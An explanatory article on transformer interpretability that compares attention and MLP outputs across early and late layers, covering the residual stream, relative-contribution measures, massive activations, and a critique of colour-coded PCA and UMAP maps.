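# Comparing attention and MLP activations in the early and late layers of a transformer

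## What attention and MLP activations are and where they are recorded

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes text and produces a probability for each token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The model processes the text through a stack of blocks, or layers, each with two components. The attention component carries information from one token to another, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at a single token. Both output vectors, which are lists of numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their answers, record these vectors at different depths and compare them. They want to know what the early blocks do with raw tokens, what the late blocks do just before the prediction, and whether attention and MLPs divide the work differently in early and late blocks.

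"Activation" usually means any number that a network computes while it runs, as opposed to its weights, which stay fixed after training. The word is loose, so the "attention activations" reported in two papers may be quite different quantities.

### From tokens to a prediction

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The model has a learned vector, called an embedding, for each vocabulary entry and looks up the one for each token. The word "bank" therefore starts with the same embedding in a text about rivers as in one about loans. In Gemma-3-4B, the open Google model that *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) examines, each embedding has 2,560 numbers and the model has 34 blocks. Some older models add a second vector for the token's position in the text. Most current models bring position in later, inside the attention component, as *Locate, Steer, and Improve*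 (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains.

From then on, each token has one running vector. Every component computes a vector of the same length and adds it to the running one, so after block 20 the vector equals the original embedding plus every attention and MLP output so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Later components have access to earlier results only because those results are still in the sum. Whatever a component adds stays there unless another component adds its negative.

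A transformer's activations can be pictured as a grid with one column per token and one row per block, with the embeddings at the bottom and the last block at the top. "Early" and "late" refer to low and high rows in this grid, not to a token's position in the text.

After the last layer, the model normalizes the final vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which yields one score (a logit) for each vocabulary entry. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. The model predicts the next token from the last token's column alone, so earlier columns affect the prediction only through the information that attention has moved into that column.

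### Inside one block

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out the standard block in four lines. With h for the residual stream on entry, a for the attention output and m for the MLP output, they come to this:

```
a      = Attn(Norm(h))
h'     = h + a
m      = MLP(Norm(h'))
next h = h' + m
```

Norm stands for a normalization step that brings each token's vector to a standard scale. The classic version subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and then applies a learned scale and shift; a common newer version skips the subtraction. Early transformers normalized after each component, but modern ones normalize before it, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. This arrangement, called "pre-norm", makes a model easier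 to analyze because the normalized copy goes only into the component, and only the two additions change the stream as it passes through the block.

Attention consists of several heads that run side by side. Each head does three things. It multiplies every token's vector by a matrix to get a "value" vector; for each token i it takes a weighted average of the value vectors of that token and the ones before it; and it multiplies the result by an output matrix. In symbols, with W_V and W_O for the two matrices, the head's output at token i is

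```
sum over j ≤ i of  A(i,j) · Norm(h_j) · W_V · W_O
```

The weights A(i,j) are the attention pattern. The head computes them by comparing a "query" vector from token i with a "key" vector from token j, then applying softmax to make them positive and sum to one. The sum of all the heads' outputs is a.

The MLP works in two steps, with a matrix on either side of a nonlinear function σ:

```
m = σ(Norm(h') · W_in) · W_out
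```

The first matrix expands the vector into a larger set of hidden values, called neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. The second matrix brings the result back to the stream's width. (Many recent models add a third matrix that gates the neurons, but the overall structure is the same.) The same matrices apply at every token. *Notes on the Mathematical Structure of GPT LLM Architectures* (2024) explains that if we stack the tokens' vectors as the rows of a matrix, the MLP handles each row independently, while attention operates across the rows. The MLP at the seventh token can therefore use information from the third token only if attention has already moved it there.

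Some models do not run the two components in sequence. For GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model with 44 blocks, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, fed both components from the same input:

```
a      = Attn(Norm1(h))
m      = MLP(Norm2(h))
next h = h + a + m
```

They did this for speed. When a model runs across several chips, each addition to the stream costs a round of communication, and the parallel design merges two rounds into one. An earlier codebase had gained 15% in throughput this way, with comparable loss early in training. (The two separate norms were an accident. The team had meant to share one, noticed too late to restart, and found in small experiments that it made no difference to performance.)

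The parallel design matters because one of the most heavily studied families of models uses it. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced a suite of models in eight sizes, built for research on how language models work. All of them use the parallel design, against the usual advice for models under six billion parameters. A Pythia block therefore has no h'. The MLP in block 5 cannot respond to information that attention in block 5 has just retrieved, which first reaches an MLP in block 6. A finding that attention gathers information and the MLP of the same block then processes it can hold in a sequential model, but not in Pythia.

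### Five quantities under one name

At least five different quantities in a block are called activations. The table gives their sizes for a ten-token text in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, which has 12 heads per block and a residual stream 768 numbers wide. Each block's MLP has 3,072 neurons, the usual four times the width of the stream.

| Quantity | What it is | Size in one block |
|---|---|---|
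| Attention pattern | Weights for how much each token draws on itself and on each earlier token | 12 grids of 10 × 10 |
| Attention output (a) | The vector that attention adds to the stream | 10 × 768 |
| Hidden MLP neurons | The values between the MLP's two matrices | 10 × 3,072 |
| MLP output (m) | The vector that the MLP adds to the stream | 10 × 768 |
| Residual stream (h) | The running sum of the embedding and all outputs so far | 10 × 768 |

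The attention pattern, often drawn as lines between words, is a poor guide to what attention adds. The size of a head's contribution from a token depends on both the attention weight and the length of that token's value vector. A weight of 0.9 on a value vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 5 contributes 0.5, more than five times as much. Zahedi and colleagues, whose software traces where a token's information came from, therefore multiply the weight by the vector's length before ranking the sources.

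The nonlinear function acts on each hidden neuron separately, which gives some reason to hope that a single neuron means something by itself. There is no similar reason for a single coordinate of the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, and rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, without changing the model's behavior. Such a rotation changes individual coordinates but preserves lengths and angles, so measurements on the stream, and on the outputs that feed it, mostly use lengths and angles.

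### The six capture points

A researcher who wants to record a block has a choice of places. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, who use the recordings for colour-coded maps, take all six of the obvious ones, in this order:

1. the normalized vector that goes into attention
2. the attention output, a
3. the residual stream after the addition of a, which is h'
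4. the normalized vector that goes into the MLP
5. the MLP output, m
6. the residual stream after the addition of m, which is the next block's h

They call the two component outputs and the two normalized inputs "pre-add" and the two states of the stream "post-add". A parallel block has no state between the two additions, so it lacks the third point. The difference between pre-add and post-add is large in practice. A post-add state at block 30 contains the embedding and the output of every component below it. Nearly all of this is also in the post-add state at block 29, so the two look much alike. A component's own output shows only what that component did.

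For example, suppose the stream has only two coordinates and a token enters a block with h = (2, 0). Attention outputs a = (0, 1), so the stream becomes h' = (2, 1). The MLP then outputs m = (1, −1), so the token leaves the block with (3, 0).

In this example, attention added 1 to the second coordinate and the MLP subtracted it again. Someone who recorded only the stream between blocks would see (2, 0) become (3, 0) and conclude that the block added 1 to the first coordinate and left the second unchanged. They could not recover either change to the second coordinate from (3, 0). Recording a and m separately shows both changes. Recording h' does too, since h' − h = (0, 1), but many studies keep only one state per block.

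Elhage and colleagues report hints that this happens in real models. They found MLP neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, so that each neuron tends to remove what it responds to. They also found attention heads that mostly attend to the current token and appear to subtract part of what is there. They suggest this may be a form of memory management, in which components free up space in a crowded stream, but they leave open whether the deletion happens always or only under certain conditions. The evidence is suggestive at best, but it is enough to make it risky to infer that a block changed little because the change between blocks is small.

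Researchers record activations by attaching a small function, called a hook, to a named position in the model. TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, part of the manual for an open-source interpretability library, explains that a hook can copy, alter or replace the value that passes through without any change to the model's code. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists the output hook of the attention component both as the residual stream after attention and as one of attention's own values, next to an older name that clearly means the attention output. This makes the hook's name ambiguous, and because the two quantities have the same shape, the shape of the recorded array doesn't show which one it is. In a sequential block, the recording is a if adding h to it gives the input to the second normalization, and h' if it already equals that input. In the toy case, a is (0, 1)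 and h' is (2, 1).

### Comparing depth across models

The same block number can refer to very different depths in different models. With blocks numbered from 0, block 10 has one block after it in a 12-block model and 69 after it in an 80-block model. Comparisons across models therefore usually use relative depth, which is the block's number divided by the number of blocks. Block 10 is at about 83% in the 12-block model and 12.5% in the 80-block model. The closest match in the 12-block model for block 10 of the 80-block model is block 1 or 2.

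A model's parameter count also doesn't determine its depth. The Pythia models have from 6 to 36 blocks. The 410-million-parameter model has 24, while the one-billion-parameter model, which is wider, has only 16. Counting from 0, block 5 is the last block of the smallest Pythia model and about a seventh of the way up the largest.

Some evidence supports comparing layers by relative depth. Csordás and colleagues fitted linear maps from every layer of a shallow Qwen model to every layer of a deep one that was trained independently. The maps fitted best between layers at the same relative depth. Because this result covers only one model family and one kind of map, it makes relative depth a sensible default for comparisons but does not establish a general rule.

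### Four ways to use a recording

A recorded vector is a list of numbers, which researchers commonly analyze in four ways. Two of these, probes and the logit lens, don't change the model's computation. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property of the text, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations. The logit lens applies the model's final normalization and unembedding to an intermediate state to show which next token the model would predict if it stopped there.

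A probe or the logit lens may extract information that the model does not use to produce its answer, so researchers also intervene during the run. Ablation removes a component's output, or replaces it with something uninformative such as zeros or an average, and measures how the prediction changes. Patching replaces an activation with the one recorded on a different input. In an illustration by Ferrando and colleagues, replacing an MLP output in a run on "Rome is in" with the one from a run on "Paris is in" changes the model's prediction from Italy to France.

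## How much attention and MLPs add at each depth

The simplest way to compare an early component with a late one is to measure the length of what each adds. A raw length means little, though, because the residual stream itself gets longer with depth. An output of length 5 is a big change to a stream of length 6 and a negligible one to a stream of length 500. Researchers therefore divide the output's length by the length of the stream that receives it, which gives the relative contribution. In a sequential block, with vertical bars for length (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), the ratios are

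```
attention:    |a| / |h|
MLP:          |m| / |h'|
whole block:  |a + m| / |h|
```

These ratios don't measure direction, so Csordás and colleagues also take the cosine between a component's output and the stream it joins. The cosine is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and it ranges from −1 to 1. A cosine near zero means the output is nearly perpendicular to the stream, which suggests that the component adds new content. A negative cosine suggests that it erases something already in the stream, and a positive cosine suggests that it strengthens something already there.

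In the toy block from the previous section, the token entered with h = (2, 0), attention added (0, 1), and the MLP added (1, −1). Attention has a relative contribution of 0.5 and a cosine of 0. The MLP has a relative contribution of about 0.63 and a cosine of about 0.32. The block as a whole added (1, 0), so its relative contribution is 0.5 and its cosine is 1, as if it had only strengthened the existing vector.

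### What a growing stream does to the numbers

Suppose a token's embedding has length 1, and every component adds a vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to everything already in the stream. By Pythagoras, the stream has length √n just before the nth update, so that update has a relative contribution of 1/√n.

| Update | Stream length before it | Relative contribution | Angle by which it turns the stream |
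|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 45° |
| 9th | 3 | 1/3 | 18° |
| 64th | 8 | 1/8 | 7° |

After 64 of these updates (the number in a 32-block model), the final vector has a length of about 8.1, and each update accounts for exactly 1/65 of its squared length. The 1st update looks eight times as large as the 64th relative to the stream only because the stream was shorter when the 1st was added.

Csordás and colleagues explain that real models start out close to this picture. Before training, normalization gives every component an input of the same scale, so the outputs have the same expected length at every depth while the residual stream keeps growing. Training could compensate by making the weights in later blocks larger, but most models train with weight decay, which penalizes large weights.

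A gradual decline in relative contribution is therefore expected, and it isn't evidence that late blocks do less. In the idealized case above, the ratio falls by a factor of only about 1.4 between the middle of the model and its end, so a much steeper drop needs another explanation.

### The drop halfway through Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues found such a drop in Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 80 blocks. They ran the model on 10 random problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems, and averaged the relative contribution of each component. The relative contribution stays fairly steady through the first half of the model. Since the stream grows rapidly there, the components' outputs must be growing too. Around the middle, the relative contribution falls sharply, most of all for attention. It stays low until the last few blocks, where it rises again.

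The cosine changes in the same place. In the first block it is near zero, which Csordás and colleagues take as a sign that the block mainly brings in context from neighboring tokens. It is then mostly positive for a short stretch and largely negative for the rest of the first half. Around the middle it turns positive, and after that the outputs tend to strengthen what the stream already contains. They interpret this to mean that the first half of the model gathers and reworks information, and the second half makes small adjustments to a prediction.

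They give two caveats about the cosines. The first is that models probably store more features than the stream has dimensions, which is called superposition. The features' directions then have to overlap, so a new feature can have a nonzero cosine with the stream simply because it overlaps with an old one.

A component may also erase and write at once, and the cosine doesn't show the new content. For example, if the stream is (10, 0) and the output is (−1, 3), the cosine is about −0.32, which counts as erasing, yet nine tenths of the output's squared length is new. It is therefore safer to read "the first half erases" as "the first half does some erasing, along with an unknown amount of writing".

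The 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 show the same drop near the middle, which partly makes up for the small number of problems. In Alibaba's Qwen 3 models, contributions drop less in the later blocks than they do in Llama, especially in the 14B model, and in the 32B model the early blocks contribute less than the late ones. The cosine pattern was similar in every model tested. The change of sign therefore seems more general than the midpoint drop, which may be partly specific to Llama.

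### Attention measured against the MLP

Another option is to divide the length of the attention output by the length of the MLP output in the same block. This ratio doesn't include the length of the residual stream, so the stream's growth can't distort it directly. Lad, Lee and colleagues plotted the ratio by depth in the first version of *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024). Csordás and colleagues describe the result as a gradual decline, with attention contributing slightly less relative to the MLP in later layers.

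A falling ratio could mean that attention outputs shrink or that MLP outputs grow. The 2025 revision of the paper reports the lengths of the MLP outputs separately for 16 models from five families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In all 16, the length grows with depth and peaks in the final layers, so growing MLP outputs probably explain at least part of the falling ratio.

Lad and colleagues treat a longer MLP output as a greater contribution to the residual stream, but they don't divide its length by the length of the stream. If an MLP output doubles in length from 2 to 4 while the stream grows from 10 to 40, its relative contribution halves from 0.2 to 0.1. The rising MLP output lengths in the models they studied are therefore compatible with the low relative contributions in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B.

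The link between this ratio and what each stage does is less settled. Lad and colleagues divide a model's depth into four stages. The first is detokenization (joining the tokens of a word or name into one representation), and the second is "feature engineering", in which the model builds features that depend on context. They listed "attention-heavy computation" as a mark of the second stage in the 2024 version but moved it to the first in the revision. This isn't surprising, since the ratio changes gradually with no natural boundary, and they themselves call the boundaries approximate. But it's worth checking which version you have before citing the paper for an "attention-heavy stage".

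Models also differ a good deal in how much attention adds compared with the MLP. Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, measured it in three vision-language models, which turn an image into a series of vectors and feed these to a language model alongside the text. They use the term "relative contribution" for something different from the ratio above, namely attention's share of the two lengths:

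```
|a| / (|a| + |m|)
```

A share of 50% means that the two outputs are equally long. At 90%, the attention output is nine times as long as the MLP output. For text tokens they found the following:

| Model | Blocks | Attention's share | Where the MLPs' contribution peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma-3B | 18 | 40–60% in most blocks | Block 7, then the last block |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 28 | 60–70% until the late blocks | Late blocks |
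| PaliGemma2-10B | 42 | Over 90% almost throughout | Early blocks |

Lad and colleagues saw MLP output rise late in all 16 of their models, and the same rise appears in two of these three. In the third, PaliGemma2-10B, the MLPs add the most near the start. The pattern can also depend on the kind of token. For image tokens in PaliGemma2-10B, the MLPs add more than attention in the early blocks, and attention adds more after that.

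Some of the difference may come from the models' designs. Gemma 2, the language model inside PaliGemma2, applies an extra normalization to each component's output before adding it to the stream. Shanbhag and colleagues' formulas are for the standard design, which doesn't have this step. In Gemma 2, an output recorded before the extra normalization can have a very different length from the vector added to the stream. The samples were also small, at 100 to 200 images, and all three models are modest in size. The measurements show that one model's profile can't be assumed to hold for another, but they don't explain why the profiles differ.

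### Massive activations at the first token

The first token in each text can distort all of these averages because a few of the stream's coordinates usually reach values far larger than the rest there, called massive activations. Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026), in *Which the Eye Fears*, found between 5 and 10 such coordinates in each of four models, with peak values from 280 in the smallest model to about 3,900 in the largest. Other tokens that carry little meaning can also have massive activations.

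A token's position seems to matter more than which token it is. Ning and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B each token in its vocabulary alone, as the first token of a text, and the vast majority produced very long vectors in the middle layers. This is a little puzzling because LLaMA has no separate vector for each position, so it must detect the first token in some other way.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces massive activations to a single layer, with no gradual build-up before it. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) follows them through the whole network and finds that one or two early components add the huge values, and one or a few late components add values of similar size with the opposite sign. The table shows where this happens in three of that paper's models, with blocks numbered from 0.

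| Model | Blocks | Components that add the values | Components that cancel them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | MLP in block 1 | MLP in block 30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | MLPs in blocks 3 and 4 | MLP in block 26, attention in block 27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | MLP in block 6 | MLPs in blocks 34 and 35 |

In between, the other components typically add 100 to 1,000 times less to these coordinates. The values persist because nothing has subtracted them yet.

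The MLPs can produce such large values because of the gating matrix that many recent models have. A gated MLP multiplies two sets of numbers that it computes from the same input. For the tokens in question, Sun and colleagues show that the output in a massive coordinate k comes to roughly

```
m_k ≈ λ_k · (s · x)²
```

Here x is the normalized input, s is a fixed direction in the weights and λ_k is a large number. Doubling the match between x and s quadruples the output. All the massive coordinates share nearly the same s, which is why they increase sharply together and stay in almost fixed proportions. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) narrows the trigger to a single coordinate of the MLP's input, which has to pass a threshold.

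A very long stream vector at the first token can have a large effect on an average. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, every output has length 1, and the stream has length 1,000 at the first token and 10 at the other 99. Computing the relative contribution at each token and then averaging gives 0.099. Averaging the lengths first and then dividing gives 0.050, because the first token roughly doubles the average length of the stream. Two researchers could therefore report figures from the same recording that differ by about a factor of two, depending on which method they used.

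Many studies therefore leave the first token out. When Ning and colleagues did so, the plateau of huge values in the middle layers disappeared. In both GPT-2 and LLaMA, vector length still grew gradually with depth and jumped sharply in the last block. Omitting the first token makes sense for studying ordinary tokens, but less so for studying attention patterns, since later tokens often direct much of their attention to the first one, which is known as an attention sink.

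### From size to importance

A component that adds more does not always matter more. The late blocks of Llama 3.1 70B add little relative to the stream, but Csordás and colleagues found that skipping one changes the prediction about as much as skipping an early one. Conversely, massive activations are the largest values in the network, but later components make little direct use of them.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues established this by measuring how much weight each coordinate of the stream gets in the matrices that attention and the MLP apply to their input. In all four models, attention's query and value matrices and the MLP's input matrices each give almost every massive coordinate less weight than almost every ordinary one in at least one layer. The key matrix shows a much weaker difference. The output matrices have no such gap, so components keep adding to coordinates that they barely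 respond to. This also helps explain why the massive values last for so long, because a component can't correct a value that has almost no effect on its output.

Massive activations have an indirect effect through normalization. When one coordinate of a vector is enormous, dividing the vector by its length shrinks all the others to almost nothing. Sun and colleagues show that the normalized vector at such a token is then nearly the same whatever the text, so it acts much like a fixed parameter that attention sinks can use. But they also suppressed massive activations by changing the model's design, without making it worse at predicting text, so the largest values are probably not the most important ones.

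Normalization weakens the link between size and importance at ordinary tokens as well. Suppose the stream is (3, 0) and a component adds (3, 0). The relative contribution is 1, as large as any in the growth example, but the next component receives the same normalized vector as before. An output of (0, 0.3) is only a tenth as long, but it turns the stream by almost 6 degrees and so changes what the next component receives. The large output does double the length of the stream, so whatever later components add will turn it less.

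The huge outputs that create a massive activation and later remove it largely cancel each other, so adding up their lengths would count the same quantity twice even though the net change is close to zero. Milder cancellation occurs within single blocks. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) measures effective rank, roughly the number of directions over which a set of vectors spreads, at the layer where the representations of Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B are most compressed. Attention raised effective rank by 5.4% on average and the MLP lowered it by 6.6%. Their effects had opposite signs in all six combinations of model and dataset.

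On those averages, the block lowers the effective rank by less than 2%, so comparing only its input and output would miss most of the change inside it. The confidence intervals are wide (1.3% to 10.6% for attention), so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. In Pythia's parallel blocks, no component receives the state "after attention" that this comparison uses.

A last problem is that the size of the attention output doesn't measure how much context matters, and the size of the MLP output doesn't measure work on the token alone, as Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*. Only attention moves information between tokens, but a vector that reaches the MLP (also called the feed-forward block) already mixes information from several tokens, and the MLP can change the proportions.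 If the input is (3, 1), with the 3 from one token and the 1 from another, an MLP that outputs (0, 5) turns the stream into (3, 6). The second token now counts for more than the first, although the MLP never had access to either token's own column.

To measure this in real models, they split each vector into parts, one for each token in the text, and followed the parts through the MLP. They then ranked the tokens by the length of their parts before and after the MLP, and measured the change as one minus the correlation between the two rankings. The average change was 0.15 in GPT-2 and 0.21 in BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. The MLPs often boosted tokens that belong together. For instance, "stud" and "ies" got one of the largest boosts in GPT-2's first layer.

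Much of this change doesn't last. In most layers the stream that bypasses the MLP is more than twice as long as the MLP's output, so adding the two largely restores the old proportions. The next normalization undoes more of the change, because its learned scale shrinks the few coordinates where the MLP's output is largest. When Kobayashi and colleagues ignored the 1% of coordinates with the smallest scale, GPT-2's score fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Nearly all of the MLP's effect on context was in about eight of the model's 768 coordinates, which can't be seen from the output's total length. They tested only small models from the BERT and GPT-2 era, so the exact numbers may not carry over to current ones. The basic point still holds, because in any transformer the MLP's input already contains information from other tokens.

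## Colour-coded maps of attention and MLP outputs

Two outputs can have the same length but point in opposite directions. One way to compare directions across many blocks at once is to draw each output as a dot on a flat map, with one colour for attention and another for the MLP. Ning and colleagues did this for GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B and found the two colours in separate regions, which they believe nobody had reported before. However, the separation could have a fairly mundane cause.

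### From thousands of numbers to two

Ning and colleagues use two methods to reduce attention outputs in LLaMA-7B from 4,096 dimensions to two, so that they can be plotted on a flat map.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. A point's positions along the first two directions are its coordinates on the map. Projecting points onto a plane never moves them further apart, so two groups that are separated on a PCA map are at least that far apart in the full space. Groups that overlap on the map may still be separated in a direction that the map leaves out.

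Ordinary PCA first subtracts the average of all the points. Ning and colleagues skip this step to keep the origin in place. The axes then depend on how far the points are from the origin, as well as how they differ from each other. For example, the points (10, 1), (10, −1), (10, 2) and (10, −2) differ only in their second coordinate, so ordinary PCA would pick that coordinate as its first axis. Uncentered PCA picks the first coordinate, even though it is the same for every point, because the squared first coordinates add up to 400 and the squared second coordinates to only 10.

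Uniform manifold approximation and projection (UMAP) instead finds each point's nearest neighbors in the full space, links them into a network, and arranges the points on the plane so that linked points are close together. This can reveal clusters that lie along curved surfaces, which PCA would flatten onto each other. But UMAP preserves neighborhoods much better than distances, so the size of a cluster or the width of a gap on the map means little. The map also depends on settings such as the number of neighbors, and it varies somewhat between runs because the method is partly random.

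### How to read colour and shade

The texts came from PG-19, a collection of books written before 1919. Ning and colleagues used 128 passages of 1,024 tokens for GPT-2 and 64 passages of 2,048 tokens for LLaMA, the longest inputs each model accepts. For these maps they left out the first token of each passage, because its massive activations would have squeezed all the other dots together. To save memory and time, they ran a preliminary PCA that cut each LLaMA vector from 4,096 numbers to 512, but they kept GPT-2's vectors at full width.

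Blue dots are attention outputs and red dots are MLP outputs. Darker shades mark earlier blocks and lighter shades mark later ones, so a dark blue dot is an early attention output and a light red dot is a late MLP output.

| Pattern on the map | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Blue and red apart, shades mixed within each | The kind of component matters more than depth |
| Dark and light apart, blue and red mixed | Depth matters more than the kind of component |
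| Dark blue, light blue, dark red and light red all apart | Both matter |
| Dark blue and dark red apart, light blue and light red mixed | The two kinds differ early and become alike later |

### Separate regions for attention and MLPs

For the PCA maps, Ning and colleagues computed the axes from all the individual outputs but plotted averages. Each dot is the average output of one component in one block at one token position, taken over 128 passages for GPT-2 or 64 for LLaMA. In both models the blue and red dots occupy clearly separate regions. They stay separate when every output is first scaled to length 1, so the separation doesn't depend on one kind of output being longer.

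The UMAP maps use individual outputs without averaging. Ning and colleagues fitted UMAP on a random 100,000 outputs and plotted a different random 500,000. They measured distance as one minus the cosine similarity, which ignores vector length. Blue and red again fall into distinct regions.

A peer reviewer worried that UMAP's randomness might make the result unstable, so Ning and colleagues repeated the UMAP runs in the 2026 version of the paper, which is in the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR. The separation appeared every time. In some LLaMA maps, though, a few outliers were so far away that they squeezed all the other points into a small area.

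They looked for the strays in the first 15 passages and found them in two. One passage, from a cookbook, had a single stray among its 90,068 outputs, which came from the block 20 MLP at a full stop. The other had 137, all from attention in block 19, and 134 of these were at a vertical-bar character. The cookbook stray and the vertical-bar strays lie almost on top of each other on the map, but the cosine between the cookbook stray and one of the others is only about 0.08. Dots that are close together on a UMAP map can therefore represent outputs that are nearly perpendicular.

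Another set of PCA maps shows the models' states at each layer. In both models, the dots clearly move across the map from one layer to the next. In GPT-2, the dots for each layer also form a wavy curve. The curve comes from the vectors that GPT-2 adds for token position, which form a kind of helix in the full space. LLaMA has no such vectors, and its pattern is less clear.

Some progression in the residual stream occurs simply because the stream is a running sum. In the idealized model from the previous section, every component adds a vector of length 1 in a new perpendicular direction. The cosine between the stream before the 36th update and the stream before the 64th is √(36/64), or 0.75. Between the 4th and the 64th it is only 0.25. The stream is therefore more similar between nearby layers than between distant ones, even though the updates are unrelated. An orderly progression from dark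 to light on the map is thus weak evidence that the model builds its answer in orderly stages.

### Only the middle blocks

Ning and colleagues left the first and last blocks out of the separation maps so that they could study the middle blocks without interference from them. The maps show only blocks 2 to 8 of GPT-2 (numbered from 0 to 11) and blocks 6 to 27 of LLaMA's 32. Ning and colleagues call these bounds "somewhat arbitrary", since there is no agreed way to say where the middle begins.

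The darkest dots in the LLaMA map therefore come from block 6, and the lightest from block 27. The maps can't show whether attention and MLP outputs are already separate in block 0 or still separate in block 31, or whether the first block's attention resembles the last block's. The missing blocks are probably also the most unusual, since vector lengths jump in the last block of both models.

It is also somewhat unclear which GPT-2 this is. The paper names GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, but that model has 36 blocks, not 12. The smallest of the four sizes listed in NVIDIA's *GPT-2* documentation page has 124 million parameters. Its 12-block design is the default configuration in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*.

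If the recordings come from the 12-block model, blocks 2 to 8 span 17% to 67% of its depth, a reasonable middle. If they come from GPT-2 Large, the same blocks span only 6% to 22%, so the "middle" map shows early blocks. An error in the model's name seems more likely than an error in the number of blocks, but this is a guess. Anyone citing the GPT-2 maps by relative depth would need to check which model the published code loads. The LLaMA maps don't have this problem.

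### What a constant offset can produce

Separate regions seem to suggest that attention and MLPs do different things with the text. A simple example shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose the stream has two coordinates. Attention outputs average (3, 0), MLP outputs average (0, 3), and both vary around their averages in the same four ways:

```
attention:  (4, 0)  (2, 0)   (3, 1)  (3, −1)
MLP:        (1, 3)  (−1, 3)  (0, 4)  (0, 2)
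```

The map has a blue cluster on the right and a red one at the top. Subtracting (3, 0) from every attention output and (0, 3) from every MLP output turns both sets into (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the clusters coincide exactly. In this example, the attention and MLP outputs vary with the text in the same way and differ only in the constant vector that each component adds.

The example would pass every test that Ning and colleagues ran. When all outputs are scaled to length 1, the attention outputs point within about 18 degrees of the first axis and the MLP outputs within about 18 degrees of the second, so the clusters stay separate. They also stay separate under cosine distance, because two outputs of the same kind have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, while an attention output and an MLP output have a cosine similarity of at most 0.6. Each dot's nearest neighbours therefore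 share its colour, and with many such points UMAP would show separate blue and red clusters.

Ordinary centering would not remove the offset either. The average of all eight points is (1.5, 1.5), and subtracting it shifts both clusters by the same amount, so the gap between them remains. Removing the offset requires subtracting a separate average from each kind of output.

Averaging over passages makes a constant offset easier to see. If the outputs in the example scattered around their averages by 5 instead of 1, the colours would overlap heavily, because the centres of the clusters are only about 4.2 apart. Averaging over 128 independent passages would cut the scatter to 5/√128, or about 0.44, and the clusters would separate cleanly. Averaging removes most of what depends on the particular text and keeps what is the same in every text, so the PCA maps reveal very little about how the components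 handle meaning. But averaging can't fully explain why the colours separate, because they also separate in the UMAP maps, which don't use it.

Real models could plausibly produce such an offset. GPT-2 adds a learned bias vector to every attention output and another to every MLP output, both the same at every token. LLaMA has no such biases, but a head that attends mostly to the first token will add nearly the same vector at almost every token.

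Even if offsets explain the maps completely, the result would still be interesting. Each block has its own attention and MLP, and nothing in the design forces the offsets of seven or 22 different attention components to be alike. If they are alike, training has given attention a shared direction across many blocks. That would show something about what the components add by default, but not that they divide the work of processing text between them.

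### Controls that would separate the explanations

Several checks could show how much of the separation comes from constant offsets, and Ning and colleagues report none of them. The simplest is to subtract the average attention output from all attention outputs and the average MLP output from all MLP outputs, then draw the map again. If the colours mix, a constant offset caused the separation. Since each block may have its own offset, a stricter version subtracts a separate average for each component in each block. The colours can then stay apart only if the attention and MLP outputs vary in different ways. Even if they do, PCA might place the two clouds of points on top of each other, for instance if one is a flat disc and the other a ball, so the check also needs a measure of shape.

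A second check is to run the same analysis on a model with untrained weights. Attention takes a weighted average over earlier tokens and the MLP doesn't, so their outputs might look different before the model has learned anything. In an untrained model the attention weights are nearly equal, so the output at token 1,000 is roughly an average of 1,000 value vectors, and the output at token 1,001 is almost the same. In random networks like this, all tokens can drift toward a single representation as depth increases, which is known as rank collapse. *Mind the Gap* (Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner, 2025) found that softmax attention adds a further kind of rank collapse at initialization.

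This worry has a precedent. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues) re-examined an award-winning paper on how language models represent concepts as directions and obtained similar results from random data. This undermines the earlier paper's conclusions about what the models had learned.

A classifier could test whether attention outputs have something in common across blocks. The researcher would train it to tell attention outputs from MLP outputs in some blocks and then test it on other blocks. High accuracy on the training blocks would not show that attention outputs have anything in common, because there are so few points to separate. GPT-2's middle blocks have only 14 average outputs, seven for attention and seven for MLPs, and in a space of 768 dimensions a flat boundary can almost always separate any seven points from any other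 seven. If a classifier trained on blocks 6 to 16 of LLaMA still worked on blocks 17 to 27, attention outputs would have a signature that persists with depth. If it failed, the difference between attention and MLP outputs would vary from block to block.

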